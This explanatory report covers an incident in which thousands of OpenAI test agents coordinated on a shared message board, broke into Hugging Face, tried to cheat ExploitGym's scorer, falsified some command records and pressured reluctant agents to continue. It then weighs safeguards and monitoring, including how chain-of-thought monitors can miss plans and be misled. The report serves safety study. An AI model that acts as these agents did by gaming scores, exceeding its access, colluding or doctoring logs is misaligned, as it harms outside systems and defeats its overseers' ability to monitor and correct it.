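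### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during other runs. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

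METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for many days. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but on 8 July some began leaving one another messages on a shared internal system. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

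Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the cheating past the test's scorer, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for ready-made solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

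OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call responders advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, while investigating an outage, staff discovered that someone had taken administrator control of the shared system. They rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day. The alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

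OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which METR added at OpenAI's request. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

### What run length contributed

Longer runs appear to have made the attack more likely. OpenAI gave agents different reasoning allowances, and those with larger allowances were more likely to use the message board. If OpenAI gave the same tasks to agents at every allowance level, this is fairly good evidence that larger allowances contributed to the difference. But an agent that runs for days has more time to find a message board, so the pattern doesn't show that agents become more willing to break rules as they work.

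Faulty tasks were another cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Impossible tasks also lengthen runs, because an agent that can't succeed may keep going until it has used its whole budget. Some of the apparent effect of run length may therefore come from the tasks.

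The number of agents mattered too. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, a test with 20,000 agents has an 86% chance of including at least one that does. Once the board exists, the other agents only have to find it. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, even in a very long run. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own attempts so that others could learn from the results.

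Training had also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents probed their surroundings more and more during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that some of this probing earned rewards. Serious forms of unauthorised communication also increased.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise other systems while taking ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. If these results hold up, a long run alone is far from enough to cause such an attack, though this one might not have happened if every agent had stopped after a few hours.

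### Reading what agents write

OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read agents' chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, it monitored many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has since used lessons from the attack to improve how its monitors detect such behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and responders had let the test continue after the alert on 27 June.

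Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a problem. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By METR's timeline, more than 11 hours passed between when the agents first found a way to extract files from Hugging Face and when they could run commands on its servers. A response within an hour would have been soon enough to limit this attack, but would be too slow for one that takes minutes.

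Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, and then joined in anyway. METR found that they were very interested in altering the records of their actions but not in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that the agents may have learned that their reasoning wouldn't affect their score, because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, penalizing models for incriminating reasoning could teach them to write more innocent reasoning instead, which would make monitoring it much less useful.

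Monitors can also miss a plan that a model never writes down. As described earlier, one rough estimate puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at 15 to 40 minutes. A plan that has to last for days would probably still leave traces, since the agent must keep it somewhere between steps. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other runs with tools.

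Records of an agent's actions can be less reliable than they look. METR found signs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined that the agent had falsified a command or its result. All the cases it found were small experiments. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but OpenAI's wording doesn't establish that they do.

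Reviewing complete runs also takes a lot of work. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing in six days, or about $300 per transcript. It had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. Routine monitoring should cost much less, but it may have the same weakness if the monitor is a similar model.

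### What each safeguard costs and catches

Developers can limit the damage from a long run in several ways, and each fails in different circumstances.

| Safeguard | Works best against | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on run length | Trouble that develops late | Quick damage, and work that continues in another run | Long jobs stay unfinished |
| Checkpoints | Damage to the agent's own files | Effects on other systems | Repeated work |
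| Narrow permissions | Access the task doesn't need | Misuse of access it does need | Setup, and blocked tasks |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Single serious steps | Harm from many small steps | Waiting for a person |
| Review of whole runs | Patterns across actions | Unwritten plans and false records | Computing and false alarms |

A limit on run length is the easiest to enforce and lets a developer keep agents within the lengths it has tested, but it would also rule out work like the geometry result. The limit doesn't help much if a new agent can continue where the last one stopped. About ten hours after starting the main message board, one agent handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Developers therefore also have to clear what a run leaves behind in shared systems. A limit can also encourage recklessness near the end of a run. METR found that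 some agents looked for others that had little budget left, and therefore less to lose, and persuaded them to run risky experiments.

Checkpoints help when the damage is confined to the agent's own work. But the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied suggest that a restored agent will often make the same mistake again. The Hugging Face incident shows a similar weakness on a larger scale. Rebuilding the shared system erased the agents' messages but did not change the models, the impossible tasks or the reasons to communicate.

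Narrow permissions limit an agent without anyone having to work out what it intends, but they still need to fit the task. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, and the agent tried to break out of its isolated environment. The company now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It is also adding independent barriers around its agents, because the attack relied on previously unknown flaws in the isolation.

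Asking for approval only before irreversible actions saves a lot of time. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a person would approve about eight actions in a 1,000-action run. At ten seconds each, that takes 80 seconds, compared with nearly three hours for all 1,000. However, it can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. For example, OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

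The approval also has to come from someone with authority to give it. During the attack, one agent recognised that it shouldn't harm Hugging Face's systems and paused. OpenAI reports that the agent carried on after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

Unlike the other safeguards, reviewing whole runs can catch harm that an agent does through a series of permitted, reversible steps. It is also the safeguard most likely to fail without anyone noticing, so it makes sense to restrict permissions and protect irreversible actions first. That way, a mistake by the monitor does less damage.

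Developers can also ask for evidence before a long run or a large training run begins. In many industries, engineers write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In August, OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather more evidence about the models' behaviour. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Waiting for this evidence is expensive, and smaller runs can't fully replace the large one, because some behaviour may appear only when a model has more training or more time to work.
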